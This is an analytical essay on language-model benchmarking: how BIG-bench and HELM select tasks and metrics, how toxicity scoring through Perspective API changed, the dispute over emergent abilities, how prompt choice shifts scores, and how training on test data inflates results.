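Those launch figures are now out of date. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a page that collects published scores, listed nine models, led by Google's Gemma 4 31B at 74.4%. Gemma 4 E4B, which is designed for phones and other small devices according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, scored 33.1%. The comparison with 2025 is rough, since an ordinary average would be higher than a harmonic one. Still, the leader is a fairly small open model, so the strongest commercial systems can probably do better. This test seems to be heading for saturation too.

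Some models still score very low. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on training models with automatically generated puzzles, tests models with around seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Before extra training, the standard model did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer to each task. The training raised its accuracy by about a quarter, to 14.29%.

Low scores can also have a duller explanation. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* has results from June 2026 for five open models, most of them from 2024 and 2025:

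| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Harmonic mean | Outputs with no answer the testers could extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 3.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 17.2% | 5.5% | 34.9% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 4.0% | 58.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B's harmonic mean score is more than twice that of GPT-OSS 20B. But the testers couldn't extract an answer from over half of GPT-OSS's outputs, and each failure lowered its score. Of the answers they did extract, about 46% were correct, compared with about 21% for Llama. GPT-OSS may have finished mainly the easier questions, so 46% may overstate its accuracy on the whole test. Even so, the ranking in the table seems to depend heavily on which models finish with a readable answer, and that isn't one of the 23 skills.

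### Selection by difficulty

By not deciding in advance what matters, BIG-bench's organisers only postponed the decision. Its 204 tasks of mixed quality were impractical as a routine test, so somebody had to choose among them. Suzgun's team later selected 23, which many users adopted in place of the full collection.

Difficulty was the main criterion at each stage. The open call asked for tasks that models couldn't yet do, BIG-Bench Hard kept those on which models still trailed the average person, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced those once models had caught up. This suits the original aim of tracking the growth of abilities, but not someone choosing a model for a job, who wants to know how well it does the job, hard or not. If models became excellent at answering questions about clinical notes, a hospital would have more reason to look at the scores, but the test would be a candidate for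 removal from a benchmark that selects for difficulty.

Tasks chosen by a criterion of this kind stop meeting it as models improve, which is why they needed replacing within three years. BIG-Bench Extra Hard used newly written questions, so it didn't need to consider how many examples a contributor had sent in 2022 or whether anyone had collected human scores. But it replaced each old task with one new task, so it kept the list of skills that those filters had produced. For example, a skill that dropped out in 2022 because its task had only 80 questions is still missing.

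## Metrics: seven measures for every scenario or one per task

HELM's team tried to measure the same seven qualities on every core scenario. In BIG-bench, contributors chose the main metric for each task they wrote.

### From 32 qualities to seven

HELM's team looked for metrics much as it had looked for tasks, by checking what researchers study. The ACL conference tracks it had used for tasks were too narrow for metrics, because some qualities the team wanted, such as calibration, had no track. The team therefore went through the calls for papers and subject lists of a wider range of AI conferences and listed the qualities each research community studies. It sorted the resulting 32 entries by what a tester would need in order to measure them.

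| What a tester needs | Number of qualities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the developer built the model | 9 | Privacy, causality, training efficiency |
| A model with a particular structure | 2 | Explainability, credibility |
| Access to the model's inner workings | 1 | Interpretability |
| Knowledge of the larger system around the model | 4 | Security, reliability |
| Knowledge of the social setting | 9 | Accountability, legality, creativity |
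| Only the model's responses | 7 | Accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, speed of response |

The team kept the seven measures in the last row. It also put back training efficiency and environmental impact, which it reports under efficiency, because some developers had published enough information to estimate them.

HELM's core metrics use only what outsiders can observe because HELM aims to compare every model. Several companies let outsiders only send text to their models and read the replies, so a metric that depended on the training data could not have been calculated for many models. The drawback is that the properties outsiders can measure may not be the most important ones. HELM's core metrics don't cover privacy or security, and a hospital that wants a model to read patients' notes probably cares about these at least as much as about how well it handles typos.

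The team also preferred metrics applicable to almost any scenario without special labels, even where a narrower metric would have been more precise. This preference affected the fairness metric most.

### Accuracy and calibration

In HELM, "accuracy" means whichever measure of correctness suits the scenario. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and accuracy is the average score over all test questions.

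| Measure | Score for one answer | Core scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the output equals the correct answer, otherwise 0 (four scenarios ignore capitals, punctuation and articles) | 8 |
| F1 | Overlap in words with the correct answer | 4 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten | 1 |
| NDCG | Quality of a ranking in which some passages are more relevant than others | 1 |
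| ROUGE-2 | Overlap in pairs of neighbouring words with a reference summary | 2 |

F1 combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the correct answer is "pirate radio station" and the model writes "radio station", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

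NDCG divides each passage's relevance grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results for the top ten, and divides the total by the highest total that any ordering could reach. If the only relevant passage comes second, the score is about 0.63.

These measures share a column in HELM's table, but a 0.6 in one row doesn't mean the same as a 0.6 in another. Some also measure quality better than others. When HELM's team asked people to rate the summaries, the ratings showed differences in quality that the automatic scores mostly didn't reflect.

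Calibration concerns the probabilities a model attaches to its answers. If a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 sentences as toxic with probability 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic. HELM measures departures from this with the expected calibration error. The testers sort the answers by the model's confidence and divide them into ten groups of equal size. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the gaps:

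ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and gets three right in each group. With two groups instead of ten, the calculation is:

(5/10) × |0.9 − 0.6| + (5/10) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15

The model is overconfident in the first group and exactly right about itself in the second.

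A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always reports a confidence of 0.6 has an error of zero, yet its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. HELM therefore also reports accuracy on the 10% of questions where the model is most confident. This measure is more relevant to someone who plans to let the model handle the easy cases and pass the rest to a person.

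### Robustness and fairness

To measure robustness, HELM's software makes a damaged copy of each question. It puts the text into lower case, contracts phrases such as "it is", misspells some of the words and adds extra spaces. The model answers both versions, and HELM keeps the lower score:

Robustness = (1/*n*) × Σ min(score on the original, score on the damaged copy)

Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly, but fails three of those eight when they contain typos. It answers only five correctly in both versions, so its robustness is 0.5, compared with an accuracy of 0.8. Robustness can never be higher than accuracy, because a question counts only if the model also answers the original correctly. If the model answered one of the other two questions correctly when it contained typos, its robustness would still be 0.5.

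The formula tests whether a model keeps its answer when an edit to the input leaves the correct answer unchanged. For BoolQ and IMDB, HELM also uses the contrast sets to test whether the model changes its answer when an edit changes the correct one. GLM, one of the most accurate models on IMDB, lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy on the altered reviews.

The main fairness metric uses the same worst-case formula with different edits. The software replaces Standard American English words with African American English equivalents, swaps gendered words such as "grandfather" and "grandmother", or replaces first names and surnames associated with one racial group with those of another. For the few datasets that already label social groups, HELM also reports accuracy for each group separately.

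### Bias and toxicity

HELM measures fairness and bias separately. Its fairness metric compares a model's accuracy across groups, while its bias metric measures which groups appear in the text the model generates, whether or not its answers are correct.

The bias metric counts words. For gender, the software counts male words ("he", "father") and female words ("she", "mother") in everything a model writes for a scenario, turns the counts into shares, and measures how far these are from an even split:

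Bias = ½ × Σ |observed share − equal share|

In HELM's example, a model uses five male words and two female ones, for a score of ½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|), or about 0.21. The worst possible score for two groups is 0.5. A second version counts these words only in texts that mention a particular profession, such as mathematician, and averages the scores over many professions.

An even split is a debatable target. A model that accurately summarises a report on a women's football match will use mostly female words, which the formula counts as bias. A bigger problem is that the measure of racial bias relies on lists of only White, Hispanic and Asian surnames, so it can't detect whether a model leaves out Black people or links them to particular jobs.

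To measure toxicity, HELM sends each output to Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates text from 0 to 1. The toxicity score is the share of outputs rated 0.5 or higher. HELM's team illustrates the calculation with three completions and marks one of them, "son of an immigrant grocer", as toxic. The phrase is harmless, so the rating was a mistake if it really came from Perspective.

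### Efficiency

Efficiency covers the cost of training a model and the time it takes to answer. HELM's team used developers' own figures for training where it could, and otherwise estimated the energy as:

Energy = number of chips × power per chip × training time × overhead

The overhead, usually 1.1, allows for things such as cooling the data centre. Multiplying the energy by the local carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour gives the carbon dioxide emitted. Meta's OPT, for example, took 33 days on 992 chips, which at 0.4 kilowatts per chip comes to about 346 megawatt-hours and 127 tonnes of carbon dioxide. BLOOM, an open model trained in France, used more energy, about 474 megawatt-hours, but emitted about 30 tonnes because French electricity produces much less carbon. The team describes all these figures as rough.

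Response time is hard to compare because companies run their models on different equipment, and a request may have to wait in a queue. HELM gives two estimates. The first keeps the company's own equipment but removes the delays caused by other traffic, which is closer to what a customer experiences. The second estimates response time on a standard set of chips and software, which allows a fairer comparison of the models themselves. Calculating the second requires knowing the model's design, so HELM could provide it only for models whose developers had published the design.

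### Why 14 combinations are empty

The gaps in HELM's table of 112 combinations follow a pattern.

| Core scenarios | Accuracy | Calibration | Robustness | Fairness | Bias | Toxicity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (two versions), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
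| MS MARCO (two versions) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IMDB, CivilComments, RAFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Eight of the gaps come from the four multiple-choice scenarios in the second row. In these scenarios the model only picks an option, so it writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six come from summarisation. HELM defines calibration for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and a summary has no such set. The team also doubted that its robustness and fairness edits would give valid results for long outputs, because it is hard to specify how the ideal summary should change when the article changes.

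Some filled cells contain little information. The expected output is a single word such as "Yes" in BoolQ, "Positive" in IMDB and "True" in CivilComments. HELM reports bias and toxicity for all three, though a model that follows the format has hardly any opportunity to produce biased or toxic text. This may partly explain why toxicity was close to zero in nearly all the core scenarios. The clearest exception was NarrativeQA, where models answer questions about stories in their own words.

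According to HELM's launch post, the benchmark would show how toxic models are while they do ordinary tasks. The table shows this, but models produce almost no text in many of its tasks.

### What seven metrics revealed in 2022

HELM's first results cover models that developers replaced long ago, but they are still useful evidence of what the extra metrics add. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated in every scenario. The correlation with fairness surprised HELM's team because earlier studies had often found that making models fairer reduced their accuracy.

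HELM's formulas make accuracy an upper limit on the robustness and fairness scores, which explains at least part of the correlation among the three. The HELM team says the result depends partly on how it chose to measure robustness and fairness.

Measuring all three scores is useful because they sometimes diverge. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion parameters, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, 72.6%. With the damaged questions included, its score fell to 38.9%. Anyone who had chosen it for its accuracy alone would not have expected it to handle real users' typing errors so poorly.

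OPT had a more troubling result on CivilComments, where models decide whether a comment is toxic. Its accuracy was about the same for comments that mention Black people (51.3%) as for those that mention White people (50.8%). On the worst-case measure, accuracy fell to 8.8% for comments that mention Black people and 24.3% for those that mention White people. Neither accuracy by group nor overall robustness would have been enough on its own to reveal this difference.

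The remaining metrics were less closely related to accuracy. On OpenBookQA, more accurate models were better calibrated, but on HellaSwag, another common-sense test, they were worse calibrated. Models with better fairness scores tended to show more gender bias in the text they generated. A single score for "harm" would have hidden the fact that T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters, produced toxic text more often than any other model in head-to-head comparisons but was among the three with the least gender bias.

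### Does accuracy on altered dialect measure fairness?

HELM's team gives two practical reasons for measuring fairness with edited questions. Most datasets don't record who wrote the text, so a metric that needed this information couldn't be computed for most of them. Editing the wording also keeps the subject and difficulty the same, so if the model starts to fail, the new wording is the likely cause.

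Swapping words doesn't turn a text into African American English, which also has its own grammar, and the team agrees that its edits are not a strong imitation of the dialect. It makes every substitution it can and expects this to exaggerate the gap between dialects, which it considers the safer error. That expectation may be right for vocabulary, but edits that leave the grammar unchanged could just as well hide a difficulty that real speakers would run into.

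HELM's targeted evaluation on real tweets gives some idea of what the edits might miss. Its scores are in bits per byte, where lower is better. Even OPT, the best model on this test, scored 1.506 on tweets associated with White users and 2.114 on those associated with African American users, about 40% higher. Some of that gap may come from differences in topic or spelling, an uncertainty that edited questions avoid.

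A less obvious problem is that HELM's fairness score measures a level of accuracy, not the gap between groups. Suppose model A answers 90% of the original questions correctly but only 70% in both dialects, while model B gets the same 60% right in either. HELM gives A a fairness score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.6, although A's accuracy drops by 20 points when the dialect changes and B's doesn't drop. This ranking is defensible, because a speaker of the dialect still gets more correct answers from A. But most people would expect a fairness score to measure equal treatment, and to see the gap they have to subtract the fairness score from the accuracy themselves.

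HELM's fairness metric is best understood as a test of whether a model stays accurate when the wording changes in certain ways. This is one part of fairness, and HELM can check it with little effort on 14 of its 16 core scenarios. A good score is weak evidence that a model treats people fairly, but a fairness score far below the accuracy score is a good reason to investigate.

### How changes to Perspective altered HELM's scores

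HELM's team knew that Perspective had flaws but chose it over newer toxicity detectors because researchers had studied it thoroughly and its limits were well known. Jigsaw could still change the service at any time, and choosing a well-studied tool didn't protect against that.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such changes in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In April 2023, only about six months after HELM's release, they used Perspective to rescore the text that 37 models had already written for RealToxicityPrompts, one of HELM's targeted evaluations. The text was the same, but the toxicity score changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking.

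OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most. Its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which took it from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Many models had nearly equal scores, so a small correction could move one past a dozen others. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places without any change in its own score. Models that HELM had added recently kept their scores because the current version of Perspective had already rated them.

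HELM's practice of adding models over time made this worse. The team gave every model the same prompts but rated the outputs with the version of Perspective running at the time. Older versions were generally stricter, so models tested earlier looked more toxic than they would have if tested later. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend re-rating a fixed set of texts whenever a new model is added, and re-rating every earlier model's outputs if the ratings have changed. They tested only RealToxicityPrompts, but HELM also uses Perspective to measure toxicity in the core scenarios, so those scores have the same weakness.

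Perspective API would raise questions of validity even if it never changed. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the service and argue that it was never fit to be the standard measure it became. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion, but annotators of its training data could label a comment toxic if it met just one half of that definition. Perspective also rates text without information about who wrote it, to whom or why.

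These choices led to errors that matter for HELM. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Other researchers found that it flags African American English too often, so a model that replied to users in that dialect could get a worse toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues add that some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. A model trained on what remains may get a good toxicity score from Perspective because it has learned to avoid whatever the service flags, including some harmless text.

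Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026 and offers users no direct help in moving to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check HELM's old toxicity scores or score a new model the same way. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's ratings of 5.9 million pieces of text for use as a reference. HELM's team released all of the models' 2022 outputs, so researchers can rate them again with a different detector. This would give a new comparison of the old models, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

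### Metrics chosen by task authors

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) reports that BIG-bench has 39 preferred metrics, including exact match, measures of gender bias and a category called "custom score". "One metric per task" is a simplification, since BIG-bench often reports several, but each task has one that its author prefers.

The advantage of letting each task's author choose the metric is that the author knows what a good answer looks like. Partial credit for overlapping words would make no sense for a task in which the model unscrambles the letters of a word. A doctor who writes questions about drug reactions might want to penalize a missed reaction more than a false alarm, because a missed one can harm a patient. A general rule such as exact match would penalize both mistakes equally.

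When each task has its own metrics, results are hard to compare across tasks, and most tasks have no score for qualities their authors weren't thinking about. A doctor writing medical questions would probably not think to check whether the model still answers correctly when the questions contain typos, or whether it becomes less accurate when the patient has a different surname. HELM's software can add its own metrics to BIG-bench tasks, which partly solves this problem.

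### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about BIG-bench's results was largely about metrics. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' scores. On a number of BIG-bench tasks, scores stayed close to chance as models grew, then rose abruptly. This worried people concerned with safety, since a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

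Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the abruptness came from the scoring. Suppose the probability *p* that a model gets one token right rises smoothly with its size. If the answer has *L* tokens and exact match requires all of them to be right, the expected score is roughly *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. If a metric counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is about *L* × (1 − *p*). For an answer of five tokens, the two develop very differently:

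| Probability of getting one token right | Exact match | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The model improves by the same amount in each row, and the number of wrong tokens falls just as evenly. Exact match barely moves at first and then rises sharply. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't, but its curve looks much like the published ones. A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. A model that would get one question in a thousand right will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and so appear to lack the ability completely.

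The researchers checked this on arithmetic with four sizes of GPT-3. When they scored the answers by exact match, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, it improved gradually. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match.

The BIG-bench analysis used published results and measured abruptness by dividing the total change in score across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next. At most five of the 39 metrics showed signs of emergence. In a separate list of cases hand-picked by another researcher, more than 92% used either exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and zero otherwise.

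That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, most cases of emergence would appear under them whatever the cause. A stronger test is to keep the task and the model's outputs the same and change only the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for Google's LaMDA models, and the sudden gains disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. With two options, the Brier score is (1 − *p*)², where *p* is now the probability of the correct option. If *p* rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the grade jumps from 0 to 1, while the Brier score only improves from about 0.30 to 0.20.

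Others objected that the smoother metrics also have faults. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose a test has four options per question, and each is correct equally often. One model always gives the first option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, while a second gives all four 0.25. Both ignore the question and are right a quarter of the time. Yet the average Brier score, summed over the four options, is 1.02 for the first and 0.75 for the second, where lower is better. Smooth improvement in the score may therefore come from a model learning to guess more cautiously before it learns to answer the questions.

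Some evidence also suggests that jumps can occur without all-or-nothing scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* shows three BIG-bench tasks on which models improved abruptly under every metric the benchmark provides, including several that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares models by how well they predict their training text instead of by size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes that paper's conclusion that some abilities appear only once this prediction error falls below a certain point, and that continuous metrics don't remove the threshold. The suddenness of these abilities was still contested in October 2026, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

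*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden on an all-or-nothing metric but gradual on a finer one. The answer probably depends on what someone wants to know. For an accountant who needs the whole sum to be right, the ability arrives quite suddenly. A researcher trying to predict what the next model can do should look at the finer metric, which may give some warning.

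Standard metrics like HELM's would not have prevented this dispute. Half of HELM's core scenarios use some form of exact match, which can produce the same kind of jump. HELM's team saw accuracy jump at around 12 billion and 50 billion parameters, but thought this was probably because the models at those sizes had been trained differently. The claim about BIG-bench was easier to test because BIG-bench often had several metrics for the same task and LaMDA's outputs were available to score again.

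## Testing every model under the same conditions

A metric can only score what a model produces, and that depends on how the tester asks. A benchmark score therefore belongs to a model together with a prompt and a rule for reading the answer. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* documents this for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. The company's engineers ran the same questions through three programs, each with five solved examples in the prompt:

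- **The code from MMLU's makers** compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest. The model can't give any other answer.
- **HELM** takes whatever the model writes next. If that is the word "Zygote", the answer is wrong, even if the correct letter was the model's second choice.
- **The EleutherAI harness**, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

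The prompts were almost the same. HELM put "Question:" before each question, while the harness left out the line that names the subject and added the word "Choices:".

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
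| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA 65B leads in two columns and comes second to Falcon 40B in the third. The columns don't differ by a constant amount, because the harness lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of the weakest. Volunteers soon changed the harness to match the original code.

### What HELM's team held constant

HELM raised the average model's coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%. These figures understate the change, because Liang and colleagues counted any published result toward the 17.9%, whether the testers had fine-tuned the model, given it five examples or given it none. The share of comparable results was even smaller. The results behind the 96.0% all come from one procedure. Most of the missing 4% involves five models that couldn't supply the probabilities some scenarios need.

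For each scenario, HELM picks five labelled examples that cover the most common answers and shows every model the same five before every question. GPT-3's developers picked new examples for each question. HELM's method is closer to the situation of someone who has only five labelled examples, but it makes the score depend on which five are picked.

The team therefore ran each test with three different sets. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst set was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores varied much more on NaturalQuestions with the source text, where davinci, the original GPT-3, scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) used only one set to save effort, and hoped that averages over all scenarios would remain stable.

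### The argument for identical prompts

Liang and colleagues' case for giving every model the same simple prompt has four premises:

1. HELM compares language models, not the systems that engineers build around them.
2. A score depends on both the model and the prompt.
3. If each model gets a different prompt, a gap between two scores may come from the models or from the prompts.
4. People should be able to use any model by writing plainly, so a plain prompt is a reasonable test.

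*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) gives an example of the third premise. Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% using a method in which the model reasons at length, and compared this with GPT-4's score of 86.4% from an ordinary five-example prompt. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

The fourth premise is a view about how models should work. HELM's team regards prompting as something users do and wanted to discourage models that need "model-specific incantations". A developer who will spend a week tuning a prompt has no reason to share this view.

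The weakest step is the one from the third premise to the conclusion. Suppose a score has three parts:

score = *a*(model) + *b*(prompt) + *c*(model, prompt)

Here *a* is the model's general level, *b* is how much the prompt helps every model, and *c* is how well the prompt suits this model. If two models get the same prompt, *b* cancels out when we subtract one score from the other, but the two values of *c* don't. Identical prompts are therefore a good control when *c* is small, but when it is large they can unfairly favor the model that the prompt suits better.

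### When the best format differs between models

HELM's team measured how large this effect can be. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible of four endings for a short text, so guessing would score 25%. OPT 175B scored 79.1% when the team attached each ending to the text separately and compared the probabilities. It scored 54.8% when they also corrected for how probable each ending was on its own, and 30.2% when the model saw all four endings together and had to answer with a letter.

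That is an enormous range for one model on one set of questions, but it isn't the hardest case for HELM. All six models in the experiment did best with the first method and worst with the third, so a tester could choose the first for everyone. No such choice exists for OpenBookQA, the science test:

| Method | OPT 175B | Anthropic's model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% | OPT by 0.2 points |
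| Separate, with correction | 58.6% | 55.8% | OPT by 2.8 points |
| Together | 30.9% | 69.6% | Anthropic by 38.7 points |
| Each model's best | 58.6% | 69.6% | Anthropic by 11.0 points |

The first three rows all meet HELM's standard of identical conditions, but together they support almost any conclusion about the two models. Anthropic's model did best with the method that worked worst for the other five models. Liang and colleagues write that this raises "fundamental questions" about whether uniform conditions are fair.

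A prompt's wording can matter as much as the method. With one version of the NaturalQuestions prompt, Anthropic's model scored 67.3%, but BLOOM's score fell from about 60% to 8.5%. Some models weren't built for HELM's procedure. T0++'s developers designed it to work without examples, and T5's developers didn't intend it to learn from prompts. HELM's team suggests that developers state how others should test their models.

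### Anthropic's objection and HELM's reply

Anthropic, a model developer, made the same complaint in 2023. It had trained its Claude models on conversations that labeled the human and the assistant in a fixed layout, and Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers without those labels. HELM left them out to stay consistent with its other prompts, and Anthropic concluded that this gave a misleading impression of Claude. HELM's own OpenBookQA results make the complaint believable, even though Anthropic has an interest in higher scores.

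When they launched HELM Lite two months later, Liang and colleagues defended generic prompts as simple and consistent. They had already made an exception for GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2, which tended to chat instead of completing a pattern. On tasks with written answers, these models got extra instructions to study the examples and copy their format. Models still lost marks for correct answers in the wrong form, which is why GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4. The team thought this penalty was justified because a program that reads a model's output needs the right format, even if a person doesn't.

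By 2024, Anthropic's service rejected any Claude 2 prompt that lacked the labels, so Mai and Liang of HELM's team had to add them. They also told Claude 3 to answer with a single letter. Even with the labels, Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% on MMLU, below the 78.5% Anthropic had reported, so missing labels can't have been the only reason for low scores.

In their full comparison, HELM's score was lower than the developer's for all eight closed commercial models, by between 1.4 and 5.0 points, but higher for 13 of the 17 open models. They don't discuss this pattern. Generic prompts may suit commercial assistants badly, or the developers may have reported results from better prompts or from unreleased versions. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because many developers don't publish enough detail about their prompts. HELM publishes all of its prompts, so critics can at least point to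 any they think are unfair.

HELM's standard conditions have since changed. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) describes a leaderboard that gives models no examples and switches off "thinking", the reasoning that some models write before they answer. It excludes models whose thinking cannot be switched off. These rules keep the conditions equal, but they test some models in a weaker mode than people would choose for hard questions.

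### The same prompt or each model's best?

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured what HELM's fixed prompts conceal. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, three general and four medical, and used HELM's software to score every answer. Each model answered with five kinds of prompt:

- HELM's usual prompt without examples;
- the same instruction in the layout of DSPy, a tool for building and tuning prompts;
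- that layout with a request to reason step by step;
- two versions in which software searched for the most helpful solved examples, and in one of them also for better instructions.

The searches used training questions that were separate from the test questions. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the new layout and 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning. The searches barely raised accuracy above 66.2%.

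| Model | HELM's prompt | Best kind of prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 60.4% | 12.6 |

o3 Mini gained least, presumably because it already reasons before it answers. The gap between the first and last model shrank from 23 points to 13.

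Aali and colleagues emphasise that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, but some of these changes are probably noise. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with HELM's prompt and trailed it by 2.2 with the best prompts, but each score has a margin of error of about three points. Taking the best of five results also favours lucky scores. In the averages above, all six models keep their places. HELM's prompts seem to give a fairly reliable ranking over many tests, but a much less reliable one on any single test.

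Someone choosing a model for a particular job has to rely on individual tests. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate a medical value from a patient's notes, which is closer to what the hospital in the earlier example needs than exam questions are. With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0%. With the best prompts, they scored 34.7% and 35.3%. A hospital that looked only at the first pair of scores would have rejected Claude, even though prompting for step-by-step reasoning was enough to remove the gap.

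The right meaning of "same conditions" depends on the reader. A shared plain prompt shows what people get if they make no special effort, while each model's best prompt shows what an engineer could get. But nobody can know that a prompt is the best, since a longer search might find a better one. The workable version is to give every model the same prompt search, with the same training questions and number of attempts, so that the procedure is identical even if the resulting prompts differ.

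Aali and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards report results for several prompts. They warn that developers could game a leaderboard that doesn't set or disclose how much searching for prompts is allowed. Reporting both kinds of score seems best because the gap between them is also useful. It was five times as large for Qwen3 4B as for o3 Mini.

Testing every model under the same conditions does not depend on who chose the tests. The EleutherAI harness can also give every model the same prompt, provided its users keep the default settings and state which version they used. Tests of AI agents also need to hold constant the software through which the model acts.

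### Exposure to the test questions

Testers can give two models the same prompt, but they can't control what each model was trained on. If a model's training data included the test questions and answers, which researchers call contamination, its score partly measures memorization. Liang and colleagues flagged the cases that developers had disclosed, but they couldn't inspect the training data for most of the 30 models they tested.

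*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* tested the effect of deliberate cheating. The researchers trained six small models, with 23 to 220 million parameters, on the public test sets of HELM Lite's ten scenarios. In one design, they trained a model on a single scenario and then tested it on all ten. After training on MMLU, a 69-million-parameter version of BART, an older model, scored 89.71% on MMLU and below 3% on the other nine scenarios.

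In the other design, a model trained on nine scenarios and then also took the tenth. These are some of the results for the same small BART when the researchers held back OpenBookQA, beside the best scores on the official leaderboard in May 2025:

| Scenario | Best official score | Small BART |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| LegalBench (law) | 75.7% | 99.5% |
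| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| NaturalQuestions without the source text | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenBookQA (held back) | 97.2% | 0.0% |

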